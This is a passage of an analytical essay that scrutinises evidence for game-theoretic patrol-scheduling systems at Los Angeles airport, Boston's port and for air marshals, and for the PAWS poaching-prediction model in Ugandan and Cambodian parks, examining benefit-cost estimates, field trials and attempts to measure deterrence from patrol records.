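| Deterrence measurement | Mathematical or qualitative | Low | Low |
| Cost study | Mathematical or qualitative | Medium | Low |

Taylor and colleagues use "accuracy" to cover both realism and how precise and repeatable a result is, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that a result is close to what happens at the airport. A calculation gives the same answer every time, so it scores high even if its assumptions are wrong. A red team, whose members play the attackers, faces the real guards and building, but it may succeed by luck one day and fail the next. The exercise is also dangerous if the guards don't know it's a test, and less realistic if they do.

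Deterrence has a low rating because measuring it requires knowing how many attacks the security deterred, which the paper calls "a generally unmeasurable counterfactual". Exceptions are possible where offences are common and defenders can vary their patrols. At an airport, the log would be empty whether the police had frightened off three groups or nobody had ever planned an attack.

The paper proposes letting the attacker in the model, or a volunteer in the laboratory, stay at home or attack somewhere else. The designers of such a test have to decide whether diverting an attack counts as success. In a footnote, Taylor and colleagues say that ARMOR has defended the airport if attackers choose another target because of it, but a national government responsible for both places may not count that as success.

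CREATE, a University of Southern California research centre that studies the risks and costs of threats and emergencies, helped to develop ARMOR and PROTECT. In January 2025 it described a framework that separates deterrence from the other benefits of a defence. In that framework, a defence can make an attack less likely, easier to detect or less damaging.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of an attack each year, half of attacks succeed, and each successful attack costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $25 million a year. Lowering the chance of an attack to 4 percent cuts this by $5 million, and so does lowering the chance of success from 50 to 40 percent. A security agency can test the second change with staged attacks, but for the first it has to rely on judgements about what attackers would have done.

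### PROTECT in Boston

An and colleagues published a comparison of real patrols in Boston before and after PROTECT was introduced in April 2011. Earlier papers on such systems had not included one.

Plots of how often boats visited each part of the port on each day of the week showed that patrols under the old schedules peaked on one day and were scarce on another. Crews visited a valuable area more often than a less valuable one on some days and less often on others. With PROTECT, the weekly low point disappeared, and the more valuable areas received more visits throughout the week. The U.S. Coast Guard also reported that the old patterns had gone and that patrols of high-value sites had increased.

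Patrol logs are good evidence of whether patrols became harder to predict, because the Coast Guard knows where its own boats went. But the published charts don't show how much harder, because the Coast Guard blurred the counts for security reasons and had redrawn the patrol areas, so the later chart has fewer and larger ones. One sign of improvement was that the lines for different areas rarely crossed any more, but that could also come from having fewer lines on the chart.

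Totals for each day of the week can also hide other patterns, such as boats that always visit two areas in the same order. A more direct test would be to give someone several weeks of patrol records and measure how well that person predicts the next patrol, first under the old schedules and then under the new ones.

Records can also show whether the software is as random as its designers intended. A Coast Guard user noticed that no patrol in a 60-day trial had started at 4 am or 4 pm and asked whether the program was broken. The researchers replied that this could happen by chance. If each of 60 patrols is equally likely to start in any of the 24 hours, a given hour has a (23/24)⁶⁰, or about 7.8 percent, chance of never being chosen. On average, 1.9 of the 24 hours would be missing, so two missing hours is about what a working program should produce.

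### The mock attackers

The Coast Guard also set up an Adversarial Perspective Team to study the port as terrorists linked to al-Qaeda might see it. The team considered what such attackers wanted, what skills and resources they had, and how strongly the patrols would discourage them. It assessed Boston before and after PROTECT and concluded that deterrence had improved.

This at least addresses the attacker's point of view, which patrol logs cannot. But An and colleagues report only the direction of the change, without a scale or an explanation of how the team reached its judgement. The team was also not independent of the changes it assessed. It gave boat crews better guidance on carrying out patrols, and An and colleagues jointly credit this guidance and PROTECT for improving the patrols. Its advice also contributed to changes in PROTECT, including the decision to model an attacker who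 makes mistakes.

The Coast Guard could have made a cleaner comparison by introducing the guidance and the software at different times or in different ports. It could then have asked mock attackers to judge patrol records without telling them which schedule had produced each one. The test would still have measured the opinions of people imagining an attack, but they wouldn't have known which answer their colleagues hoped for.

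### From no reports to some

Before PROTECT, patrols had made no documented reports of illicit activity. Afterwards, crews reported more of it, with no increase in boats or other resources. An and colleagues say this supports the model's effectiveness, and Perrault and colleagues repeat the finding. Businesses in the port remarked that the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere.

The Coast Guard's budget hadn't grown as the airport police's had, but its crews had new instructions that could help explain the change. While working with the researchers, the Coast Guard had also replaced the distinction between "covered" and "not covered" with several activities that a crew could carry out at each place. Crews who spend longer in an area and follow better guidance may notice more, however the area is chosen.

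Suppose smugglers make 100 trips a month through a port, and patrol crews never report one because the patrols are easy to avoid. A new schedule scares off half the smugglers and lets crews spot 10 percent of the remaining trips, so reports rise from 0 to 5 even though smuggling has fallen. But reports would also rise from 0 to 5 if smuggling stayed the same and crews started recording things they used to ignore. An and colleagues don't say how many reports there were or what they concerned, so readers can't tell which explanation fits better.

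Smuggling and other port offences also differ from terrorism, which PROTECT was built to counter. More reports of illicit activity could mean that patrols are more observant, which would help against both kinds of threat, but the reports don't show whether a terrorist group has changed its plans.

Later praise often came from people who had worked on the project. Craig Baldwin, a Coast Guard programme manager, told USC Viterbi Magazine that he thought the randomised patrols had reduced the likelihood of an attack. A fact sheet from CREATE (2025) quotes Joe DiRenzo of the Coast Guard's research centre as saying that PROTECT had "significantly influenced" maritime security policy. Both men knew the system well, but they had co-authored the PROTECT paper, so their praise isn't an independent evaluation.

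A more formal survey had a similar weakness. Byrd, Maya and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Satisfaction Feedback on R&D Projects*, used PROTECT to try out a questionnaire on the benefits of government research. The two respondents, a member of the research staff and the former director of the centre that had funded the project, both estimated a 50 percent improvement in operations. The questionnaire takes 5 to 10 minutes, and respondents who don't know the baseline are asked to treat earlier performance as 100 percent. Byrd and colleagues were testing whether the form worked, so their result doesn't show how much safer Boston had become.

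### Did the systems save $100 million?

Kim and colleagues, who propose using security games to oversee AI, write that these games have saved the US government more than $100 million, citing two studies from 2020. Farrow and von Winterfeldt's *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* examined airport patrols and the assignment of air marshals to international flights. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* examined ten research products chosen by Coast Guard staff.

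The second study estimated total net benefits of about $385 million for ten products, with a range from $54 million to $877 million. Most of the estimated benefit comes from products unrelated to patrol schedules, including a hurricane flood model, swabs for detecting explosives and a tool for spotting hoax emergency calls. *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* (Maya, 2019), a set of slides on the same ten products, lists median net benefits of $29.0 million for ARMOR and $35.5 million for PROTECT, which add up to $64.5 million, about a sixth of the total.

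The total therefore exceeds $100 million only if it includes IRIS, the air marshals' system. In *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022) put the median net benefit of IRIS at $529.8 million, which is 89 percent of the $594 million total for the three systems. With IRIS included, "over $100 million" is a cautious summary of these estimates, but "saved" poorly describes what the economists counted.

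Of these systems, ARMOR comes closest to a real saving. Maya's calculation covers the ten years from 2008 to 2017 and assumes that the airport needed two teams for its checkpoints and patrols instead of four. With a quarter of the work at overtime rates, the estimated saving is $3.03 million a year. Extra seizures of drugs and weapons add $145,000. The slides appear to contain an error, since they list 15 additional drug seizures at $1,000 each but enter $130,000, though this hardly affects the total. About 95 percent of ARMOR's estimated benefit is payroll savings, and none of it comes from preventing or deterring attacks.

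Maya lists the benefit under "cost savings with the same risk level", so the $3 million estimate assumes that two teams with ARMOR protect the airport as well as four without it. Taylor and colleagues had found a similar advantage for dog teams, but only in the model. They also reported that the airport had a larger budget and was running more checkpoints than before. If the police did not cut their teams by half, that figure is an estimate of what equal protection would otherwise have cost. Because the airport police work for a city agency, most of any real saving would have gone to Los Angeles, not the federal government.

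PROTECT's $35.5 million, by contrast, is a value placed on better protection. Maya classifies it as reduced vulnerability at the same cost, and An and colleagues say that the Coast Guard used the same resources as before. The figure covers six years of past use and four years of expected future use, so part of it was a forecast when Maya presented it.

Economists need a way to value the extra security from a system like IRIS without knowing how likely an attack is. Farrow and von Winterfeldt argue that relative improvements can be valued even when the absolute level of security is unknown, "given the rationality assumption", which presumably means that the agency was already spending its money sensibly. If a government rationally spends $800 million a year on marshals, a schedule that makes them 5 percent more effective might be worth about $40 million a year. This method doesn't require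 an estimate of the chance of a hijacking, but economists can't use it to show that the marshals were worth $800 million, and someone still has to justify the 5 percent.

Von Winterfeldt and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties. Looking back on 25 such analyses, they describe the estimates as order-of-magnitude and say the benefits were the hardest part to work out. Estimating how well an agency performed before it had the new tool was "both challenging and indispensable". Maya also warns in the slides that the ten products are not representative of the government's research, since Coast Guard staff had rated candidates on their likely success and impact. CREATE's researchers carried out the analyses, and CREATE had helped develop the approach underlying all three systems. Peer review gives some protection against bias, but an outside team might have chosen different assumptions about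 the baseline.

### Audits and critics

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how the Coast Guard and the air marshals make decisions about risk. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2011) found that the Maritime Security Risk Analysis Model, the Coast Guard's main tool for assessing threats to ports, met the Department of Homeland Security's criteria, but that more training could help staff use it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) looked at how air marshals cover some 29,000 flights a day and found that the service had taken steps to fulfil its core mission.

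A 2016 audit, cited by Farrow and von Winterfeldt, called for the air marshals to make better use of risk when deciding where to deploy. IRIS had been in use for seven years by then, but it deals with international flights, and the audit concerned the service's wider strategy. Auditors can make such judgements even if no attack has occurred, because they can check whether an agency has ranked its targets and followed its plan. A sound plan is a reason to expect deterrence, but such an audit doesn't measure how much the plan deters.

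A Coast Guard presentation published by ORAU, a consortium of research universities, explains that the numbers are uncertain because terrorism is a "data-poor problem" in which analysts don't know how often to expect attacks and rely heavily on expert judgement. It also lists attackers' shifts from one place to another as a difficulty. The same uncertainties affect the payoffs in a security game, so replacing intuition with an equilibrium calculation doesn't remove them.

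Critics have focused more on the air marshals than on the software that schedules them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the service doesn't reduce risk enough to justify its cost. It says that marshals can cover little more than 5 percent of flights, and asks how officials can tell which flights are dangerous when no terrorist has boarded an airliner in the United States with hostile intent since 2001. The Star Tribune opinion piece *America's sky police should be asked to stand down* puts the annual cost at $825 million and says that marshals averaged 4.2 arrests a year during the 2000s.

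The arrest figure is weak evidence because a marshal service that deterred every hijacker would make few arrests, as would one that had no effect. Cato's question is harder to answer. IRIS can assign marshals well only if somebody knows which flights attackers would prefer, and after almost two decades of IRIS schedules there is no public record of hijackings to check those judgements against. If the critics are right that marshals add little security, making them somewhat more effective also adds little, and the $529.8 million estimate for IRIS is much too high.

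### What became of the systems

The airport police kept ARMOR for about ten years after their internal evaluations, according to Perrault and colleagues. Maya's figures show that they used the original software until 2013 and a version called AVATA from 2014 to 2017. The upgrade cost $250,000, plus $150,000 in fees over three years. CREATE's 2025 fact sheet still lists the airport police, the air marshals and the Coast Guard as users of versions of ARMOR.

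Perrault and colleagues reported in 2020 that the air marshals were still using IRIS and that the Transportation Security Administration had independently evaluated it and found it useful. A system that an agency uses every day for a decade must at least produce schedules people can follow. It may also save planners a lot of work, an advantage Taylor and colleagues list for ARMOR.

After the patrols in Boston, the Coast Guard tested PROTECT in New York and in Los Angeles and Long Beach, aiming to release it across the service. The developers also adapted it for ferry escorts in New York, Boston and Houston. Because a ferry moves, the planners had to consider an attack at any point on its route, instead of choosing from a fixed list of targets.

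Some of the same researchers later studied offences that are common enough to count. Fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro was frequent and they had direct access to the data, which made a field trial possible. In wildlife reserves, rangers could go to the places where a model predicted snares and look for them.

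## Do predictions of poaching hold up in the field?

Poachers can afford to set many snares. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) puts the cost of a snare at as little as $0.50 to $2, and setting one takes so little skill that both local villagers and organised gangs do it. Rangers carry GPS devices and log their routes and finds, often in a program called SMART. Researchers therefore have many finds to count and can divide the total by the kilometres walked.

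The records still miss a lot of poaching. Animals can't report it, and rangers in Uganda patrol only about 60 percent of their protected areas each year, according to *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data* (Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues, 2018).

### From patrol records to a risk map

PAWS divides a park into cells of one square kilometre and time into periods of about three months. A cell is positive for a period if rangers recorded poaching there, and negative if they patrolled it and recorded none. The model learns from features such as slope, animal density and distance to roads, rivers and villages. It also uses patrol effort (kilometres walked) in the previous period, because recent patrols may have deterred poachers.

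Positive cells can be very rare. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) gives their share as 14.3 percent at Murchison Falls and 4.7 percent at Queen Elizabeth, both in Uganda, and 0.36 percent at Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. The paper describes the imbalance as up to 1 in 200, but its counts for Srepok work out at 1 in 279, or 1 in 402 in the dry season. A model that predicted no poaching anywhere in Srepok would be right more than 99 percent of the time but useless. The researchers therefore left out many of the negative cells when training the Srepok model.

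Negative records, where rangers found no poaching, are less reliable when the rangers patrolled less. A cell is probably clear if they walked 6 km in it and found nothing, but they may have missed something if they walked only 200 metres. PAWS therefore trains several models on the same records and combines their predictions. One model learns from every negative, and the others ignore negatives from cells patrolled less than a cutoff, which rises from one model to the next. All of them keep every positive, since a snare in the log is proof of poaching.

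The 2019 version can use Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty is high in the southeast of Murchison Falls, for example, where rangers have rarely patrolled. The patrol planner values a cell at

*U* = *g* × (1 − *βν*)

where *g* is the predicted chance of finding poaching there, *ν* is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β* sets how much the planner should care about it. The planner then looks for routes that start and end at a patrol post and have the highest total value.

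### Gains calculated from old records

Xu and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty increases the detection of snares by 30 percent on average. They calculated this increase by making one set of plans with the uncertainty penalty and one without, then scoring both with the penalty included. They did not measure it from snares that rangers found in the field.

Suppose the model gives a remote cell a 30 percent chance of a find, with an uncertainty of 0.8, and a familiar cell a 20 percent chance, with an uncertainty of 0.1. If *β* is 1, the remote cell scores 0.06 and the familiar cell 0.18. A planner that ignores uncertainty chooses the remote cell and scores a third as much as one that accounts for it, even though the model predicts that a patrol there is more likely to find a snare. As with ARMOR's dog teams, the researchers scored the plans with the same formula they had used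 to produce the winning plan. The "150 percent" improvement that Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues report for an earlier planner is also a gain in predicted detections.

The penalty also has the side effect of steering rangers away from the places with the fewest records. Xu and colleagues note that managers could instead use the uncertainty map to send patrols to those places and fill the gaps in the records.

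A model's accuracy on old records depends heavily on its inputs. A common score, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random positive cell above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. For Murchison Falls in 2016, Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues report 0.93, and Xu and colleagues report 0.68 for a similar model. The earlier model's inputs included how far rangers walked in each cell during the period it was predicting. That distance helps predict where rangers will record a find, but nobody knows it in advance, so Xu and colleagues left it out. They also trained on fewer years of data, which may explain some of the drop.

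### Queen Elizabeth, 2016 and 2017

*Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, by Gholami, Ford and colleagues, reports the first field test, which lasted one month. Rangers patrolled two areas of about 9 square kilometres that the model rated as risky and that they had seldom visited. They found an elephant with its tusks cut off, a roll of elephant snares, an active wire snare and a cache of ten antelope snares. The three snare finds exceeded the monthly average of 0.73 in and around those areas since 2003.

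The average may be low only because rangers seldom went there. They would probably have found more snares by walking more, whatever the model predicted. Xu and colleagues call the trial inconclusive because it had no control group.

The next trial, which began in November 2016, compared areas with high and low predicted risk. In *Taking it for a Test Drive*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues describe choosing 27 areas of 9 square kilometres, all close to patrol posts, and excluding places that rangers had visited unusually often or rarely. The model predicted poaching in more than half the cells in each of the 5 "high-risk" areas, and in a smaller share in each of the 22 "low-risk" areas. The researchers didn't tell the rangers which areas were which.

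Over five months, rangers made 15 finds in 130 km of walking in the high-risk areas and 4 finds in 322 km in the low-risk ones. The researchers compared finds per kilometre because rangers had walked farther in each high-risk area (about 26 km) than in each low-risk one (about 15 km). The rate was about nine times as high in the high-risk areas. The paper also gives a figure of twelve times, which matches the ratio of the rounded rates, 0.12 and 0.01. A year earlier, rangers had averaged 0.04 finds per kilometre across the whole park.

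Most of this difference came from one area. Only two of the five high-risk areas had any finds, and the published mean and standard deviation imply that one had 12 and the other 3. Three low-risk areas also had finds. If the risk labels had been assigned at random, the high-risk group would have contained at least two of the five areas with finds about 22 percent of the time.

The eight-month trial at Queen Elizabeth described in later papers is the same trial, continued until June 2017, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation. Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues count 17 finds in the high-risk areas and 5 in the low-risk ones, with nearly equal monthly effort in the two groups. They must have counted differently from the earlier paper, which reports 19 finds by the end of March, because they report only 13 by the end of April. Their significance tests are also puzzling. They give a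 p-value below 0.001 for the first three months, when rangers made a single find, which had a 5 in 27 chance of landing in a high-risk area by luck.

The same paper sorts the 27 areas again using a newer model, which puts 20 of the 22 finds in high-risk areas. This sorting took place after the rangers had finished, so it is another test on old records. The newer model also rated up to ten areas as high-risk at a time, compared with five before.

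### Murchison Falls and Srepok

Xu and colleagues ran larger trials with three risk groups. At Murchison Falls they chose blocks of 4 square kilometres that rangers had rarely patrolled, so that the model couldn't succeed by repeating the places already in the log. At Srepok they chose five blocks of 9 square kilometres for each group, from places that had below-average patrolling and met the park manager's criteria, such as being near a road. They again did not tell the rangers the risk levels.

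| Trial | Predicted risk | Cells with poaching | Kilometres patrolled | Positive cells per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 6 of 18 (33%) | 71.6 | 0.08 |
| | Medium | 5 of 21 (24%) | 31.9 | 0.16 |
| | Low | 2 of 10 (20%) | 12.6 | 0.16 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 17 of 36 (47%) | 197.4 | 0.09 |
| | Medium | 7 of 34 (21%) | 83.4 | 0.08 |
| | Low | 1 of 13 (8%) | 45.1 | 0.02 |
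| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 14 of 42 (33%) | 103.8 | 0.13 |
| | Medium | 5 of 40 (13%) | 111.4 | 0.04 |
| | Low | 0 of 36 (0%) | 84.1 | 0 |

In every trial, rangers found poaching in a larger share of cells in the groups predicted to be riskier. But at Murchison Falls, they did not search the groups equally. In the 2017 trial there, they walked about 4 km in each high-risk cell and 1.3 km in each low-risk cell, and they found less poaching per kilometre in the high-risk cells.

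Patrol length distorts both measures. Longer patrols raise the share of cells with a find, but they lower the rate per kilometre, because a cell counts only once however many snares it holds. One way to allow for both effects is to assume that every kilometre has the same chance of producing a cell's first find. If that chance were the same in high-risk cells as in low-risk cells, rangers should have found about 9 positives in the high-risk cells in 2017 and about 4 in 2018. They found 6 and 17. The 2017 result is no evidence for the model, though it rests on only two finds in low-risk cells. The 2018 result is hard to explain by patrol effort alone.

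Xu and colleagues take the extra walking as a sign that rangers already sensed which areas were worth searching. If so, the model's predictions match the rangers' judgment, but they help only where they improve on that judgment. The trials compared high-risk areas with low-risk ones, not with the places rangers would have chosen themselves.

Srepok provides the clearest result, because rangers put similar effort into each risk group and found no poaching in the low-risk areas. In February and March 2019, they found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and none of the low-risk cells.

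The best-known number from Srepok is the more than 1,000 snares that rangers removed in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300. This is weaker evidence. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but in only 19 cells within the trial's blocks over two months, so at least 13 of the 32 were outside those blocks. The park also had more than twice as many rangers as in 2016. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing a trial with historical averages, since staffing and funding change.

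None of these trials tested the patrol planner. At Srepok, for example, the rangers received only the coordinates of each block's centre and planned the patrols themselves.

### Moving patrols to the hotspots

In *Improving Law Enforcement Effectiveness and Efficiency in Protected Areas*, a separate team (Critchlow, Plumptre, Andira and colleagues, 2016) used rangers' records to direct patrols at Queen Elizabeth towards places where they predicted illegal activity. Detections rose by more than 250 percent in some cases, with no extra rangers. Gholami, Ford and colleagues describe the trial as a controlled experiment in three areas with nine patrol posts, and say that the increase was significant in two of the areas.

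This trial comes closer to answering a manager's question than a comparison of high-risk and low-risk areas, because it shows what a park gains by reallocating its existing rangers. The gain is still measured in detections. University of York's *Poaching patrol* (2016), a press release about the trial, says in its headline that the new methods "decrease illegal activities", but the results it describes are improvements in detection.

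The confusion could affect how a park is run. In the same release, Margaret Driciru of the Uganda Wildlife Authority says the authority uses rangers' data to measure how threats are changing. If patrols move to the hotspots and log more than three times as many offences, that measure will show a surge in poaching even if poachers haven't changed their behaviour.

### Finding snares and preventing poaching

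Suppose poachers set 100 snares a month and ordinary patrols remove 10, leaving 90. With a good risk map, patrols remove 30. The poachers notice the losses and set 20 more, which costs them $40 at most. Detections have tripled, but there are still 90 snares in the park. The map would pass a test of prediction but show no improvement on a test of protection, which measures the harm that remains.

A fall in finds can be just as misleading. If 200 snares have built up in a seldom-visited area and poachers add 20 a month, rangers who find half the snares on each monthly visit will remove 100 the first time, then 60, then 40, and eventually about 20. The patrols would seem to be driving poachers away, even though the poachers hadn't changed their behaviour. The trials in rarely patrolled areas may have benefited from a backlog like this.

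The blind trials, especially at Srepok, are good evidence that PAWS can locate current poaching in places rangers don't know well. They are much weaker evidence on whether the map would stay accurate once rangers followed it. At Queen Elizabeth, the trial patrols were added to normal duties elsewhere in the park, so most poachers there faced much the same patrols as before. According to the University of York release, poaching locations varied little from year to year over 12 years of records, but those records reflect poachers' behaviour under the patrols of those years.

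Risk maps also go out of date as parks hire more rangers, the price of illegal wildlife goods rises, and loggers change the landscape. Xu and colleagues had up to 18 years of records for each park but trained on only the last three years before each test, because older data predicted less well.

To test whether patrols guided by the map protect animals better than the usual patrols, researchers could randomly assign areas to one or the other for a year or more. Separate teams would then count the animals, or search for snares with equal effort in all the areas, including neighbouring land where poachers might have gone. *Unlocking the value of ranger-based monitoring* (2025), a review of rangers' data, discusses when a park should add other kinds of monitoring to its patrol records. Dancer (2022), in *Evidence of deterrence from patrol data*, calls it "poorly understood" whether and how even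 ordinary patrols reduce rule-breaking within a site, although researchers have tried to estimate deterrence from the Ugandan records.

### PAWS and ranger software since 2019

PAWS is often mentioned with a figure of 800 parks, which was the number of protected areas using SMART. The developers hoped to bring PAWS to all of them through SMART. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020), a survey, dates the partnership with SMART and Microsoft to 2019 and lists field tests in Uganda, Cambodia, Malaysia and China. In 2020 Perrault and colleagues wrote that the integration was under way. SMART has since described a field test at the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize, where rangers had logged years of patrols. But a park can use SMART to keep records without running predictions, so the number of parks using SMART doesn't show how many rangers use PAWS.

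The software around PAWS is changing. A 2025 agreement will combine SMART with EarthRanger, a rival platform that shows patrols and animals in real time, into a single system called SERCA. Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026) reports that development began this year. According to The Observer, Uganda's wildlife authority has used EarthRanger since 2021, starting at Murchison Falls and later adding Queen Elizabeth. Both Ugandan parks that tested PAWS therefore now have EarthRanger, although PAWS's developers planned to build it into SMART.

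Some recent work measures wildlife as well as detections. ATTA's *Open-source tools drive anti-poaching gains in Africa* (2025), an article from a travel trade body, summarises a study of Kafue National Park in Zambia, where managers used SMART and EarthRanger together. Patrols covered more than 210,000 km and made 322 apprehensions in 2021, while reported threats declined and carnivore populations held steady or grew. Those are the right outcomes to measure, but the article credits software for coordinating patrols and analysing data, so it does not test PAWS's risk maps. It also does not compare Kafue with similar parks that lacked the software, so the carnivores might have done as well without it.

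## Can deterrence and displacement be measured from patrol records?

Suppose a park contains 100 snares and rangers find 10 percent of them. The park then doubles its patrols, which raises the share found to 20 percent, and the number of snares falls to 70. Rangers now find 14 snares instead of 10, even though there are 30 percent fewer. A manager who looked only at the number found would think poaching had increased.

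Most of the evidence on whether patrols deter poachers comes from patrol records. ICCS, a conservation research group at the University of Oxford, points out that patrols are meant to change behaviour, while ecological surveys are meant only to observe it.

### Finds per kilometre

The usual correction is to divide finds by patrol effort, giving a measure conservationists call catch per unit effort. If the rangers in the example walked 100 km at first and 200 km later, finds fell from 0.10 to 0.07 per kilometre, a 30 percent drop that matches the drop in snares. The measure works as long as every kilometre has the same chance of revealing each snare.

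It fails when patrols already cover most of the ground. Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, calculate the number of finds as

*D* = [1 − (1 − *z*)ᴱ] × *A*

where *A* is the number of snares present, *E* is patrol effort and *z* is the chance that one unit of effort reveals a given snare. If *z* is 10 percent and there are 100 snares, one unit of effort finds 10 and two units find 19, so the rate hardly changes. But ten units find 65 and twenty find 88. Finds per unit drop by a third even though the number of snares is the same.

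The rate can also change because rangers become more skilled or move to known hotspots, poachers hide their snares better, or animals migrate and poachers follow them.

Even a perfect count of snares wouldn't show that patrols deter poachers, because rangers also lower the count by removing the snares they find. Suppose poachers set 19 new snares every month whatever the rangers do, and a tenth of the snares that rangers miss break or disappear each month. If rangers find 10 percent of the snares, the number settles at 100: rangers remove 10, another 9 break or disappear, and poachers add 19. If rangers find 20 percent, the number settles at about 68, and they remove about 14 a month. These figures are almost the same as in the opening example, even though the patrols here deter no one.

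### How many snares do searchers miss?

O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring*, measured detection probability directly by hiding dummy snares in Keo Seima Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Seven teams set 115 plastic-string snares, counting a line of several as one, in 22 plots of one square kilometre. Two other teams then searched each plot separately, walking about 2 km each. The teams included local people with hunting experience, who knew where to look.

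On average, a search found 20 percent of the snares. Teams found 26 percent in dense evergreen forest and 15 percent in more open mixed forest, although the researchers had expected the dense forest to be harder to search. A manager who compared the number of snares found in each habitat could mistake a difference in visibility for a difference in poaching.

In a real park nobody knows how many snares there are, so analysts have to estimate detection from repeated searches. One method uses the overlap between two teams' finds. The first searches in Keo Seima found 21 snares and the second found 25, of which 11 were the same. If the searches were independent, the second teams should have found the same share of all snares as they did of those 21 (11, or 52 percent), which implies a total of about 48. The true total was 115. Some snares were probably much easier to find than others, and most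 of the overlap between the teams' routes was on trails. Correcting for imperfect detection helps, but this estimate would still have left out more than half of the snares.

### Occupancy models

Occupancy models also use repeated visits, but they estimate the number of places with any poaching rather than the number of snares. Suppose rangers visit 100 cells twice. They find snares in 20 cells on the first visit, and in 10 of those 20 on the second. This suggests that rangers have a 50 percent chance of finding snares when they visit a cell that has them, so about 40 cells have snares, including some where rangers found nothing either time.

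Moore, Mulindahabi and colleagues (2018), in *Are ranger patrols effective in reducing poaching-related threats within protected areas?*, applied such a model to ten years of records from Nyungwe National Park in Rwanda. The number of snares, camps and poachers that rangers found rose from 2,759 in 2006 to 9,473 in 2015. But the estimated share of cells with any of these threats fell from 69 percent in 2006 to 58 percent in 2016. Rangers had patrolled more often, and the estimated chance that a visit would detect an existing threat had risen from 6 to 13 percent.

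That decline depends heavily on the correction for the early years. In 2006 rangers found threats in only about 20 percent of cells, and the correction added the other 49 percentage points. If the true figure had been 50 percent, threats would have spread over the decade. The model also counts a cell with one snare the same as a cell with a hundred. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that detection may have improved partly because threats became denser, in which case the park could have had more snares in fewer cells.

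Patrols clearly made existing threats more likely to disappear. In a cell that no patrol visited, an existing threat had a 7 percent chance of being gone the next year, compared with 20 percent after 20 visits and 57 percent after 50. But the number of patrols had no discernible effect on whether threats appeared in cells that had been clear. If patrols frightened poachers away in general, they should have reduced new threats too. The result fits better with rangers clearing snares, or with poachers giving up a place only after losing snares there.

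The 10 percent figure in this study is the average chance that one visit to a cell with threats detects at least one of them. With 31 visits a year, the chance of detecting at least one during the year is about 96 percent. Later papers often cite the study for the claim that rangers remove only 10 percent of snares, which is a different quantity.

### The Ugandan deterrence study

Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, said they were the first to demonstrate measurable deterrence in real poaching data. They used patrol records from 2010 to 2016 for Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls, the Ugandan parks that later tested PAWS. For each square kilometre and period, they modelled the probability that rangers would find illegal activity as

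*P* = logistic(*a* + *β* × current effort + *γ* × past effort)

where logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The term *a* is the cell's attractiveness to poachers, which the model estimates separately for every cell. Current effort is how far rangers walked in the cell during the period, and *β* captures how much more they find by walking farther. Past effort is how far they walked there in the previous period. If patrols deter poachers, *γ* should be negative.

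The model has to include current patrol effort because it varies from month to month. An earlier study found that poaching seemed to fall where rangers went from high to low effort, but rangers who search less will find less even if poaching hasn't changed.

The estimate of *γ* is negative for both parks and every time interval. In the three-month data for Queen Elizabeth, *β* is 0.685 and *γ* is −0.077 for each standard deviation of effort, or roughly 1.5 km. Walking that much farther in the current period almost doubles the odds of a find, while having walked that much farther in the previous three months lowers them by about 7 percent. In the yearly data, *γ* is −0.306, which corresponds to 26 percent lower odds.

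The researchers then replaced past effort with the number of past finds. Poachers rarely meet rangers, so a missing snare may be the main sign that a patrol has passed. Of 2,063 poaching observations at Queen Elizabeth, only 111 involved seeing a poacher. The coefficient on past finds was also negative, at −0.097 in the three-month data and −0.516 in the yearly data. Xu and colleagues concluded that removing snares deters poachers more than walking farther does. In the monthly data, however, past finds had a weaker effect than past effort (−0.135 versus −0.165).

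Finally, they added past finds in the surrounding cells to the model. Their coefficient was positive, so finds in one cell made finds in neighboring cells more likely in the next period. They interpreted this as displacement to nearby parts of the park.

### Does the evidence hold up?

The negative coefficient on past patrol effort could come entirely from rangers removing snares. Rangers who walk farther in March remove more snares, leaving fewer to find in April, even if poachers set as many as before. Xu and colleagues describe deterrence as a benefit beyond snare removal, but their model has no term for the snares left behind, so it cannot separate the two effects.

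Estimating each cell's attractiveness from its own record creates another problem for the result on past finds. Suppose rangers find snares in a cell in three periods out of six, in random order. After a period with a find, only two of the other five periods have one, so the chance of a find in the next period is 40 percent. After a period without a find, it is 60 percent. A model that compares each period with the cell's own average can mistake this pattern for deterrence. The distortion is worst when there are few periods, as in the yearly data, where the paper reports its strongest effects.

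The paper also gives no standard errors, so readers can't judge how much the coefficients might differ by chance. The results for the two parks are suspiciously similar.

| Park | Period of past effort | Period of finds | Average *a* | *β* | *γ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | 3 months | 3 months | −9.284 | 1.076 | −0.162 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 1 month | 1 month | −9.285 | 1.074 | −0.165 |
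| Murchison Falls | 1 year | 3 months | −9.287 | 1.062 | −0.216 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 1 year | 1 month | −9.287 | 1.061 | −0.217 |
| Murchison Falls | 1 year | 1 year | −8.563 | 2.159 | −0.306 |
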